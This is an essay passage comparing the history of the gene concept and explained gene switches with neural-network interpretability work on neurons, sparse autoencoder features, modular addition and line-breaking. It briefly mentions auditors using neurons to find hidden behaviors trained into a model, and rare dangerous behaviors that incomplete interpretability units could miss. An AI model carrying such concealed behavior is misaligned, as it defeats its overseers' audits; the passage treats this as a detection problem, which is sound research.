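| The DNA for one working product of any kind | 3 | One each for P, Q and R |
| The union that Gerstein and colleagues proposed | 2 | One for P and Q together, one for R |

Proteins P and Q share exons A and D, so under Gerstein and colleagues' definition they are one gene. R shares no letters with either, so it is a separate gene. Counting one gene per protein also gives two genes, but these are one for P and one for Q, with none for R.

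Benzer's test gives no consistent count here, because it works only if genes don't overlap. An animal with damage to B on one chromosome and to C on its partner can still make both proteins, since each chromosome supplies the one that the other cannot, so the test assigns B and C to different genes. Damage to A stops a chromosome from making either protein. An animal with damage to A on one chromosome and to B on the other therefore cannot make P, so the test assigns A and B to the same gene. For the same reason, it assigns A and C to the same gene, even though it assigns B and C to different ones.

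### Gene skepticism and the replies

Some philosophers and biologists concluded from such cases that there are no genes at the molecular level, meaning there is no single correct way to divide DNA into them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kitcher's 1992 summary that "a gene is whatever a competent biologist chooses to call a gene". Thomas Fogle went further and wanted biologists to drop the word and talk about exons, introns and other specific elements instead.

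Waters replies that the skeptics were looking for the wrong kind of concept, and he thinks geneticists use two clear ones. The classical gene, which appears in his difference principle, is whatever part of a chromosome causes a difference in a trait. The molecular gene is always a gene for a linear sequence l in a product p in a cellular context c. Waters writes it as ⟨n, l, p, c⟩, where n is the DNA that determines the sequence. In the invented example, the gene for the first RNA copy is all 1,000 letters, while the gene for protein P in liver cells is 390 letters in three pieces. A biologist who counts the introns as part of the gene in one sentence but not in the next isn't necessarily contradicting herself, because she may be talking about different products.

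This is a good answer to the charge that gene talk is incoherent, but it concedes much of the skeptics' case. On Waters's account too, nobody can count the genes in a stretch of DNA without first choosing the products. Since liver and nerve cells carry the same DNA, whatever makes one produce P and the other Q must lie outside the sequence.

Waters thinks DNA is still special, for the modest reason that many different changes to it cause correspondingly different changes in the RNA copied from it. The enzyme that does the copying is necessary for making RNA, but it does not determine the RNA's sequence. Waters allows that the splicing machinery is also partly like DNA in this respect.

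The dial also helps explain why genetics kept advancing. Evelyn Fox Keller, another historian of the gene concept, thinks biologists will go on talking about genes partly because they can change them to get definite and repeatable effects. Waters similarly argues that biologists study DNA so much because it lets them trace and manipulate many processes, whether or not it directs them. To do this, they need to know which letters they changed and what happened next, but they don't need to settle where a gene ends. For example, the link between repeats and nerve-cell decay in Huntington's disease is the same whether or not introns count as part of the gene.

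Biologists also kept the older definitions for the jobs they suited. Plant breeders still mostly need the gene that predicts a trait, while people who label sequences in databases need a fixed structural definition so that their labels match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys found that biologists in different subfields prefer different gene concepts. Keller considers the term's vagueness an advantage, because it lets people who use different experimental methods talk to one another.

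The vagueness also led to mistakes. Lenny Moss, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes a gene that predicts a trait from a gene that serves as a resource in development. The gene "for" blue eyes is a good predictor because, when one resource is missing or altered, the rest of development goes on without it and the eyes come out blue. People who confuse the two kinds of gene come to believe, wrongly, that this gene contains the instructions for making blue eyes.

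### From neurons to features

Interpretability began with neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an ideal image model in which each neuron responds to one thing, such as the color red or a left-facing curve. The paper's explanation of why real neurons often don't, the superposition hypothesis, persuaded much of the field that neurons were the wrong unit. Early attempts to interpret the neurons of language models seemed to confirm this. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14, and that an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable that same year.

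A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose one concept gives two neurons the activations (1, 1) and another gives them (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both concepts, but a researcher can still recover the strength of each exactly. Half the sum of the activations gives the first, and half the difference gives the second. Strict superposition requires more concepts than neurons, which makes some interference unavoidable.

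In both cases, directions look like better units than neurons, and sparse autoencoders became the standard tool for finding them. Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's actual list of concepts.

### Features that change from run to run

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. An older autoencoder design gave more overlap than the newer one. The features could still be meaningful, since each run could find a different part of a very long list, but neither run found the whole list.

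Larger dictionaries also do more than add features that smaller ones missed. When a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, so a feature for French text might be replaced by separate features for French recipes and French news. Leask and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), moved features from a large dictionary into a small one. Some improved the small dictionary's reconstruction of the model's activity by adding information it had lacked. Others could replace features it already had. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that many features were combinations. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is hard to say which of these features is basic.

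Chanin and colleagues described a problem that is harder to notice in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A feature that seems to mark words beginning with S can be inactive on some of them, such as "short", because "short" has its own feature that already includes this information. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it learns to use one feature for "short" instead of two. A researcher who trusted the label "begins with S" would not know that the feature misses some of these words.

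Dictionaries also leave out part of what the model does. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a single layer's activity with the best autoencoders' reconstruction of it usually makes a language model predict text no better than one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power.

Readable labels are weaker evidence than they appear. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, cite work in which sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that, analyzed by the usual methods of the time, seemed to show the fish responding to photographs of people. The idea that directions stand for concepts also has problems. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, added one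 direction to a model's activity at four strengths, and the model performed a different task at each. If the direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should have produced more of the same behavior.

The comparison with genetics is less reassuring here than one might expect. Biologists disagree about how to define a gene, but two who adopt the same definition and agree on what a stretch of DNA produces will find the same genes in it. Two runs of a sparse autoencoder find different features even when the definition, network and data are the same. This is more like having an instrument whose readings don't repeat than like having several concepts of the gene. Neurons avoid the problem, since everyone who opens a given weight file finds the same ones.

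### The return to neurons

Early in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. In an essay that October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to InceptionV1, the image model that had supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. He had once found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He retrained the model using later improvements in network design, with the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

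He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. If networks combined unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons, the smaller versions should instead have had many neurons that each responded to unrelated concepts. This comparison is probably his best evidence, because the two explanations predict different results, but it comes from image models.

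Cammarata's evidence for language models is an audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, with different effects, and he calls each sign a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many apparent mixtures result from growth during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one job.

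In November, Goodfire published a more systematic study. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

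They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a description like "Colorado" is enough to rule out most random text. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with ones a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong description should not repair any damage.

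Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, studied what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were spread across neurons, and they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

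Part of the disagreement with earlier work comes from a change of definition, much like the shift in genetics from defining genes by traits to defining them by their products. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel has two unrelated functions if they are defined by what activates it, but only one if they are defined by what it adds to the output. The 2023 and 2026 ratings therefore do not simply contradict each other.

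### How far the neuron results extend

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the sparsity result holds for other models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high.

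| Model family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

They also found that the 92.2% figure depends on which neurons are counted. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has one expert that is always on, and the ablation left it untouched. When that expert's neurons are counted, the original procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the same loss.

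This evidence shows that complete accounts get longer as models grow, not that individual neurons are hard to read. Nobody will read 286,000 neurons to understand one token, but someone with a narrower question, such as why a model refused a particular request, may need far fewer, since the 2.9% limit applies to everything the model predicts.

The researchers also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, the expert neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When they sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. A correct description of a neuron might therefore have to be "responds to this, among the tokens that the router sends here", where the condition about the router resembles the cellular context c in Waters's definition of a gene. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges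 and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

testingthewaters raised a different doubt, that the results may depend on which texts the researchers used. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, and on prompts written to defeat a model's safety training.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to accept much of Cammarata's case without giving up superposition. She expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The two might differ because of their sizes. In the Llama model with the "John" neuron, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers for each token, while the 32 layers contain about 459,000 neurons in all (14,336 each). Every neuron writes its output into the same 4,096 numbers, so the residual stream needs compression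 much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

If she is right, neurons are good units for one part of the network and overlapping directions are an unavoidable feature of another. Readable neurons would not make the connections between them readable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with perfectly chosen features, squeezing everything through the residual stream can create strong apparent connections between components that never work together. Explaining behavior by circuits still requires a choice of units because, as CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, researchers have not settled what a circuit is.

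### Good handles and complete lists

The history of genetics suggests that any of these units can be useful in experiments without being the one true part of the system, and that researchers can judge a unit by what happens when they change it. By that standard, neurons already do fairly well. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their activating texts and their outputs, without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors trained into a model. A sparse autoencoder feature that passed the same tests would be just as legitimate a unit, even if another training run would not have found it.

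Geneticists could also work with handles because they rarely needed a complete list. Morgan could map the white-eye gene without knowing how many other genes a fly has. A company looking for the cause of a known fault in its model similarly may not need a complete list of units. It does need one to show that the model has no hidden dangerous behavior, because the behavior could lie in whatever the units leave out. Sparse autoencoders leave out the activity they fail to reconstruct. What neurons leave out includes the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off. Doing so raised average loss by 2.9%, but a behavior that appears in one conversation in a million would hardly affect that average.

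## Small switches and small networks explained completely

If a system is small enough, researchers may be able to list every part that matters. A complete explanation of it should meet three requirements. It should identify the parts and what each one does. It should predict, in numbers, the results of experiments that researchers did not use to develop it. And someone should be able to build the behavior from the listed parts, because the attempt will fail if a part is missing. A few gene switches in bacteria and their viruses come close to this standard, and so does at least one very small neural network.

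### The lambda switch

Phage lambda is a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. After it injects its DNA, either lysis or lysogeny usually follows. In lysis, the cell fills with new viruses and bursts. In lysogeny, the viral DNA joins the bacterium's chromosome and stays silent, and the cell copies it at every division. If something such as ultraviolet light later damages the cell's DNA, the silent virus switches to lysis.

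Two proteins hold the virus in one state or the other. The lambda repressor keeps the genes for lysis off, and Cro keeps the repressor's gene off. A short piece of DNA between the two proteins' genes has three operator sites, O1, O2 and O3, where either protein can attach. The *cro* gene's promoter, where transcription starts, overlaps O1 and O2, and the repressor gene's promoter overlaps O3.

In the silent state, a pair of repressor molecules attaches to O1 and helps a second pair attach to O2 beside it, an effect called cooperative binding. The two pairs block the *cro* promoter. The pair on O2 also helps the transcribing enzyme start on the repressor's gene, so the repressor maintains its own supply. When there is too much repressor, it also covers O3 and stops its own production. DNA damage activates a bacterial protein called RecA, which causes repressor molecules to cut themselves in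 two. The sites then empty and the cell starts making Cro, which attaches first to O3 and prevents the cell from making new repressor.

Ackers, Johnson and Shea (1982), in *Quantitative model for gene regulation by lambda phage repressor*, put this account into numbers. Three sites that are each empty or occupied give 2³ = 8 arrangements. Each arrangement gets a weight

cⁿ · e^(−ΔG/RT)

where c is the concentration of repressor pairs, n is the number of pairs on the DNA, ΔG is the binding energy (more negative for tighter binding) and RT is a measure of thermal energy. The probability of an arrangement is its weight divided by the sum of all eight weights.

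Cooperative binding makes the switch respond more sharply to a fall in repressor concentration, as a simplified case with only O1 and O2 shows. Suppose the weight is 1 when both sites are empty, 1 when only O1 is occupied, 1 when only O2 is, and 25 when both are, because the bound pairs stabilize each other. The weights sum to 28, so the *cro* promoter is free 1/28 of the time, or about 4%. If the repressor concentration falls tenfold, the weights become 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25, and the promoter is free 69% of the time. Without cooperation, a repressor that blocked the promoter equally well at the start would leave it free only 49% of the time after the same fall.

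The binding energies came from test-tube experiments in which an enzyme cuts DNA wherever no protein covers it. From these energies, Ackers and his co-authors predicted that at the concentrations found in cells, the repressor would shut off the *cro* promoter almost completely and leave its own promoter highly active, as a stable silent state requires. The result is impressive because the numbers came from measurements of the parts, not from the behavior to be explained.

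### What lambda researchers found later

The original parts list for the lambda switch left out a second group of three operator sites, more than two thousand DNA letters from the first. In 2001 Ian Dodd and colleagues showed that repressors on the two groups bind to each other and bend the DNA between them into a loop, and that the repressor cannot limit its own production effectively without this loop. A model that includes both groups, Cro and the transcribing enzyme has 1,200 arrangements instead of eight, according to *Cooperativity leads to temporally-correlated fluctuations in the bacteriophage lambda genetic switch*.

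Some of the listed details also mattered less than biologists had thought. Standard accounts relied on the repressor binding most strongly to O1 and Cro to O3. In 1999 John Little and colleagues replaced O3 with a copy of O1 in some phages, and O1 with a copy of O3 in others. Both kinds could still form lysogens and switch to lysis after DNA damage, though the silent state was easier to disturb.

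Shota Atsumi and Little went further in 2006 and replaced both Cro and the lambda repressor with unrelated bacterial repressors. They tried many combinations of parts and found phages that behaved much like normal lambda. But these phages needed the replacement for Cro to maintain the silent state, even though it was meant to be absent from that state.

Infections of genetically identical cells in the same flask can end differently. Based on a 1998 simulation, Adam Arkin and colleagues attributed this to chance in chemical reactions that involve few molecules. Ten years later, François St-Pierre and Drew Endy found that cell size partly predicts the outcome.

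Zeng, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection*, made phages with a fluorescent coat, so that they could count the phages on each cell and film what followed. Lysogeny was more common in cells with more phages and in shorter cells. The data fitted a rule in which each phage independently goes toward lysis or lysogeny, and the cell survives only if all of them go toward lysogeny. For m phages in a cell of length ℓ (relative to the median), the chance of lysogeny is [f(m/ℓ)]ᵐ, where f rises with the concentration of phages. Their fitted curve gives these values for a cell of median length:

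| Phages | Chance that each goes toward lysogeny | Chance of lysogeny for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

In a cell 20% shorter than the median, one phage has a 53% chance instead of 42%, so part of the apparent randomness came from unmeasured differences between cells. Some randomness remains, though Trinh, Székely and colleagues later traced more of the variation to phage DNAs that arrive at different times and compete for the cell's resources (*Cell fate decisions emerge as phages cooperate or compete inside their host*, 2017).

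The repressor and Cro may not even be enough to produce a reliable choice. Avlund, Krishna and colleagues (2010), in *Minimal Gene Regulatory Circuits for a Lysis-Lysogeny Choice*, generated random gene networks on a computer and kept those that responded to the number of phages as lambda does. Networks of two proteins like the repressor and Cro worked in simulations without noise but failed in simulations with it. Adding a third protein, modeled on lambda's CII, made the networks much more robust.

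Biologists are still working on this question. Two phages bring twice as many copies of every viral gene as one, which by itself favors neither outcome. *Counting to two* (Harju, Guessous and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple link to the host's machinery, such as an enzyme that breaks down a viral protein, could make the extra copies favor one outcome. The explanation of lambda therefore comes close to the three-part standard for how the virus stays silent and later switches, but not for how an infection first turns out.

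### Two states in the lac operon

The lac operon is a group of *E. coli* genes that are transcribed together and let the cell take in and digest lactose. A repressor keeps the genes off until an inducer, a molecule related to lactose, disables the repressor. One of the genes encodes a pump that brings in more inducer, so a cell that has switched on tends to stay on.

Ertugrul Ozbudak and colleagues measured this in 2004 with an artificial inducer that cells can import but not digest. Cells that started in the off state switched on only above about 30 micromoles per liter, while cells that started on switched off only below about 3. Between those levels, a cell's state depended on its history. In their model, the amount of inducer inside the cell, x, settles where

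x(ρ + x²) = k(1 + x²)

Here k increases with the amount of inducer outside, and ρ is the factor by which the repressor can reduce production. Two stable states are possible only if k rises, falls and rises again as x increases. The slope of k is zero where x⁴ + (3 − ρ)x² + ρ = 0, which has two distinct positive solutions only when ρ is greater than 9.

A repressor that is too weak should therefore leave only one state. Ozbudak and colleagues weakened it by giving cells extra DNA that soaked up repressor molecules. With enough of this DNA, the cells' state no longer depended on their history, so the explanation had correctly predicted the result of a new experiment. But the team did not find two states when they fed the cells lactose itself, so the explanation fits the laboratory condition better than the natural one.

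Other researchers have used parts of the lac system to test predictions over a wider range of conditions. *Tuning transcriptional regulation through signaling* (2017) tested one model across operator sites of different strengths and cells with different numbers of repressors. But good predictions do not always identify the mechanism. *Reconciling kinetic and thermodynamic models of bacterial transcription* (Morrison, Razo-Mejia and Phillips, 2021) compared seven models of a single repressor acting at a single promoter. Several gave the same average output, and distinguishing them required data on the variation between cells.

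Lambda's tolerance of rearranged parts is not typical. *Plasticity of the cis regulatory input function of a gene* showed that a few single-letter mutations in the lac control region can make it require both of its input signals, respond to either one, or ignore one of them.

### Exact adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis

*E. coli* swims in straight runs and tumbles now and then to change direction. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate becomes more concentrated, the bacterium tumbles less often for a while and then returns almost exactly to its old rate. This lets it respond to further changes at any concentration.

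Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a mechanism in 1997. One enzyme adds small chemical tags to the receptors at a constant rate, r, and another removes tags only from active receptors. If A is the receptors' activity and m the number of tags, then

dm/dt = r − bA

Attractant lowers A, so tags accumulate and raise it again until the two terms balance at A = r/b, which does not depend on the concentration of attractant. A cell with twice as much of the tagging enzyme settles at a different activity, but it still returns exactly to that activity after each change in attractant.

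Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by varying the amount of the tagging enzyme, up to about fifty times normal. The tumbling rate and adaptation time changed a great deal, but the cells still returned exactly to their starting rate. Barkai and Leibler had derived a property of the whole system from how its parts interact, without knowing most of the quantities precisely. For such questions, an accurate rule about one enzyme can be more useful than many measurements.

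### Switches that engineers built

In 2000 Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a toggle switch in *E. coli* from two genes whose proteins each repress the other. If u and v are the amounts of the two proteins, their model is

du/dt = a/(1 + vᵇ) − u
dv/dt = a/(1 + uᵇ) − v

where a is the maximum rate of production and b measures cooperation. Take a = 10 and b = 2. The amounts stop changing when u(1 + v²) = 10 and v(1 + u²) = 10. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (u − v)(1 − uv) = 0, so either u = v or uv = 1.

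If uv = 1, the first equation becomes u + v = 10, and the two stable states have amounts of about 9.9 and 0.1, in either order. If u = v, both equal 2, but this state is unstable. A small difference between u and v grows at a rate of 0.6 times its size, because a little more of one protein reduces the other by more than breakdown can correct. With b = 1, the subtraction gives only u = v, so the single steady state has both at about 2.7 and the cell has no memory.

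In five of the six versions, the real cells stayed in either state after the chemical or heat pulse that had flipped them ended. The other version failed, probably because one repressor was too weak. The experiment is a strong test of the principle because the engineers chose the parts, one of which was lambda's own repressor.

The same year, Michael Elowitz and Leibler connected three repressors in a ring, so that each turned off the next. Their "repressilator" made cells glow and fade about every two and a half hours, but only around 40% of the cells oscillated visibly, and the timing was irregular. The simple equations predicted the oscillation but not the irregular timing or the cells that didn't visibly oscillate. Building a behavior from parts also shows only that those parts are sufficient to produce it. *Potential Energy Landscape and Robustness of a Gene Regulatory Network* appeared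 seven years after the toggle switch and still called lambda's great stability a long-standing problem.

### A network that adds on a circle

The neural network most like lambda is a small one that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network had 512 neurons and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorized those it was trained on. After many more passes through the same data, it also got the other sums right, a delayed improvement called grokking.

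They found that the network places each number a at the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, for a few whole numbers k that they call key frequencies. For each possible answer c, it then computes a score close to the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the key frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One frequency would be a poor guide, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

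The identified parts describe the network well. A formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Ablating any key frequency made the network worse, while ablating everything in its output except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

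They also learned something new from the explanation. By measuring how much the network's performance depended on the key frequencies during training, they found that the circuit had largely formed before the answers to unseen sums suddenly improved. They still could not predict when the improvement would come. As for rebuilding, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that Andrey Gromov constructed mathematically for a similar but simpler network, but that solution uses every possible frequency rather than a handful.

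### Clock or pizza

Networks do not all seem to solve this task in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, because it adds two angles. They found that a similar network without adjustable attention instead averages the two points on the circle, a method they called the "Pizza".

On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. The midpoints of other pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the center, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the center, although the sums differ. The network handles such pairs by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.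 Zhong and colleagues' example network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

Many of their networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks that had learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12% of networks with two to four layers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' example networks and examined all the neurons of each frequency together. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, the input to those neurons was close to a plain sum of the two points. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one general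 scheme. Each neuron is active for a range of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the network picks the answer where the ranges for several frequencies overlap.

The earlier tests could not easily have settled this. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied each formula to artificial data generated by the other method and found that it still accounted for 81% of the variation. Its own networks fell clearly on the Clock side of one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, so the labels remain in use. Nanda and colleagues' replacements showed which quantities the neurons supply to the output, but much less about how the neurons obtain them. Researchers now agree on the frequencies and the form of the final scores, but three years after the first account they still disagree about a step in the middle, even though anyone can run the network on every possible input. *On the Mechanism and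 Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still addressing why training produces these circles.

### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Large language models are much harder to explain. The best-explained mechanism in a commercial model is probably Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking circuit, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Some text, such as old emails, keeps every line under a fixed length. To continue it, the model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives text as tokens rather than letters. If lines hold 50 characters, the current one has 42 and the next word needs ten, the model should start a new line.

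Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the total as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Other heads rotate this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which signals that the end of the line is near. One such head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances. Later features compare the space left with the length of the likely next word.

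Ablating the six dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Substituting the activity typical of a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. This suggested that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count, and it did. Most of the 180 character pairs that the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

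By the three-part standard, this explanation has a good but unfinished parts list, and it correctly predicted the direction of a new experiment's result but not its size. Nobody has rebuilt the behavior from the parts. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model determines the line width from several earlier lines or how it handles words longer than one token. A simplified version of the final comparison scored 0.91 at identifying real line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

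### What the choice of cases leaves open

Researchers chose all these systems partly because they expected to be able to explain them. Lambda has few genes and two outcomes that are easy to tell apart. Modular addition has a known answer for every input. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well and researchers can easily check, because the mechanisms are more likely to be clear. This is sensible advice, but it means we can infer little from a list of successes about what share of a model's behavior anyone could explain this way.

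Some evidence already suggests that the share is limited. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models on four other tasks, such as tracking indentation or how deeply brackets are nested. They found the curves when the model could compute the quantity from individual tokens. The representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape when the model had to combine information from several places or extract meaning.

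The cases are also easier to separate from their surroundings than most behavior is. Biologists could treat the rest of the cell as a constant background when explaining how lambda stays silent, but not when explaining how an infection turns out, because the cell's size and enzymes affect the outcome. The line-breaking explanation similarly takes the next word as given, although most of a language model is for choosing that word.

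## Surveys of recurring wiring patterns in gene networks and trained models

A survey can, in principle, avoid the bias of hand-picked cases. Researchers take all the known connections in a network and look for small wiring patterns that occur too often to be explained by chance. If a few patterns recur, and each has a known function, researchers can understand much of the network without studying every part individually. Biologists began looking for such patterns around 2000, when they first had enough data.

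### What systems biologists promised

By then, sequencing projects had listed nearly all the genes of yeast, *E. coli* and the fruit fly, and new instruments could measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Knowing the genes explained less than many people had hoped, because few functions belong to a single molecule. For example, yeast cells amplify the faint chemical signal of a potential mate, but no single protein does this alone.

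Kitano (2002), in *Systems Biology*, compared a list of genes and proteins to a list of an airplane's parts. He thought even a diagram of their connections was like a road map without the traffic. He wanted systems biologists to find out how the connected parts behave over time, and how to control and redesign them. He hoped that comparing many circuits would produce a "periodic table" of regulatory circuits. He also expected detailed cell models to help predict the side effects of drugs, and he could imagine regulators one day requiring such simulations, as they require earthquake calculations for tall buildings.

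Biology has gained a great deal of data but few general principles. Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026), in *The power of theory in the life sciences*, point out that biologists now have vast atlases of cells and machine-learning models that predict gene activity from DNA, yet cannot explain how interacting molecules give a cell its identity. They argue that neither a catalog nor an accurate prediction amounts to understanding, since a model can correctly predict a cell's response for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. Aghayeva (2026), in *On the Role of Theory in Biology*, also argues that theory has contributed more to discovery in biology than people usually assume.

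The Biologist's *The new era of predictive biology* draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that the tools of systems biology failed to scale beyond the simplest interactions, and that biologists should make prediction their main task. Fine and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a premature theory can direct attention to whatever is easiest to explain. Neither side thinks wiring diagrams alone have explained the cell, but recurring wiring patterns are probably the best candidate for a general principle that came out of them.

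### Counting patterns against chance

*Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) maps 424 operons in *E. coli*. The map links one operon to another if the first encodes a transcription factor that regulates the second. It has 519 links, not counting operons that regulate themselves.

There are thirteen ways to connect three operons. In the one called a feed-forward loop, X regulates Y, and both X and Y regulate Z. The map contained 40 of these loops. To find out whether 40 is a lot, the researchers scrambled the map by repeatedly picking two links and exchanging their targets, so that A→B and C→D became A→D and C→B. Every operon kept its number of incoming and outgoing links, but the larger patterns became random. They made 1,000 scrambled networks and counted the loops in each. The measure of surprise is

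Z = (real count − mean count in randomized networks) / standard deviation in randomized networks

The real network had 40 feed-forward loops and the randomized networks had about 7, plus or minus 3, so Z is (40 − 7)/3 = 11. The published value is 10 because it was calculated from unrounded figures. The feed-forward loop is therefore a network motif, a pattern that occurs far more often in a real network than in randomized ones.

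The expected number of loops depends on how one scrambles the network. If 519 links fell completely at random among 424 operons, it would be about (519/424)³, or 1.8. Keeping each operon's number of links raises it to 7, because a few transcription factors have so many targets that they often share some by chance. Comparing the real network with the completely random one would therefore exaggerate how unusual the loop is.

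Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, applied the method to other kinds of network, including the nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* and the logic gates on electronic chips.

| Network | Feed-forward loops found | Expected from randomized networks | Published Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Yeast genes | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
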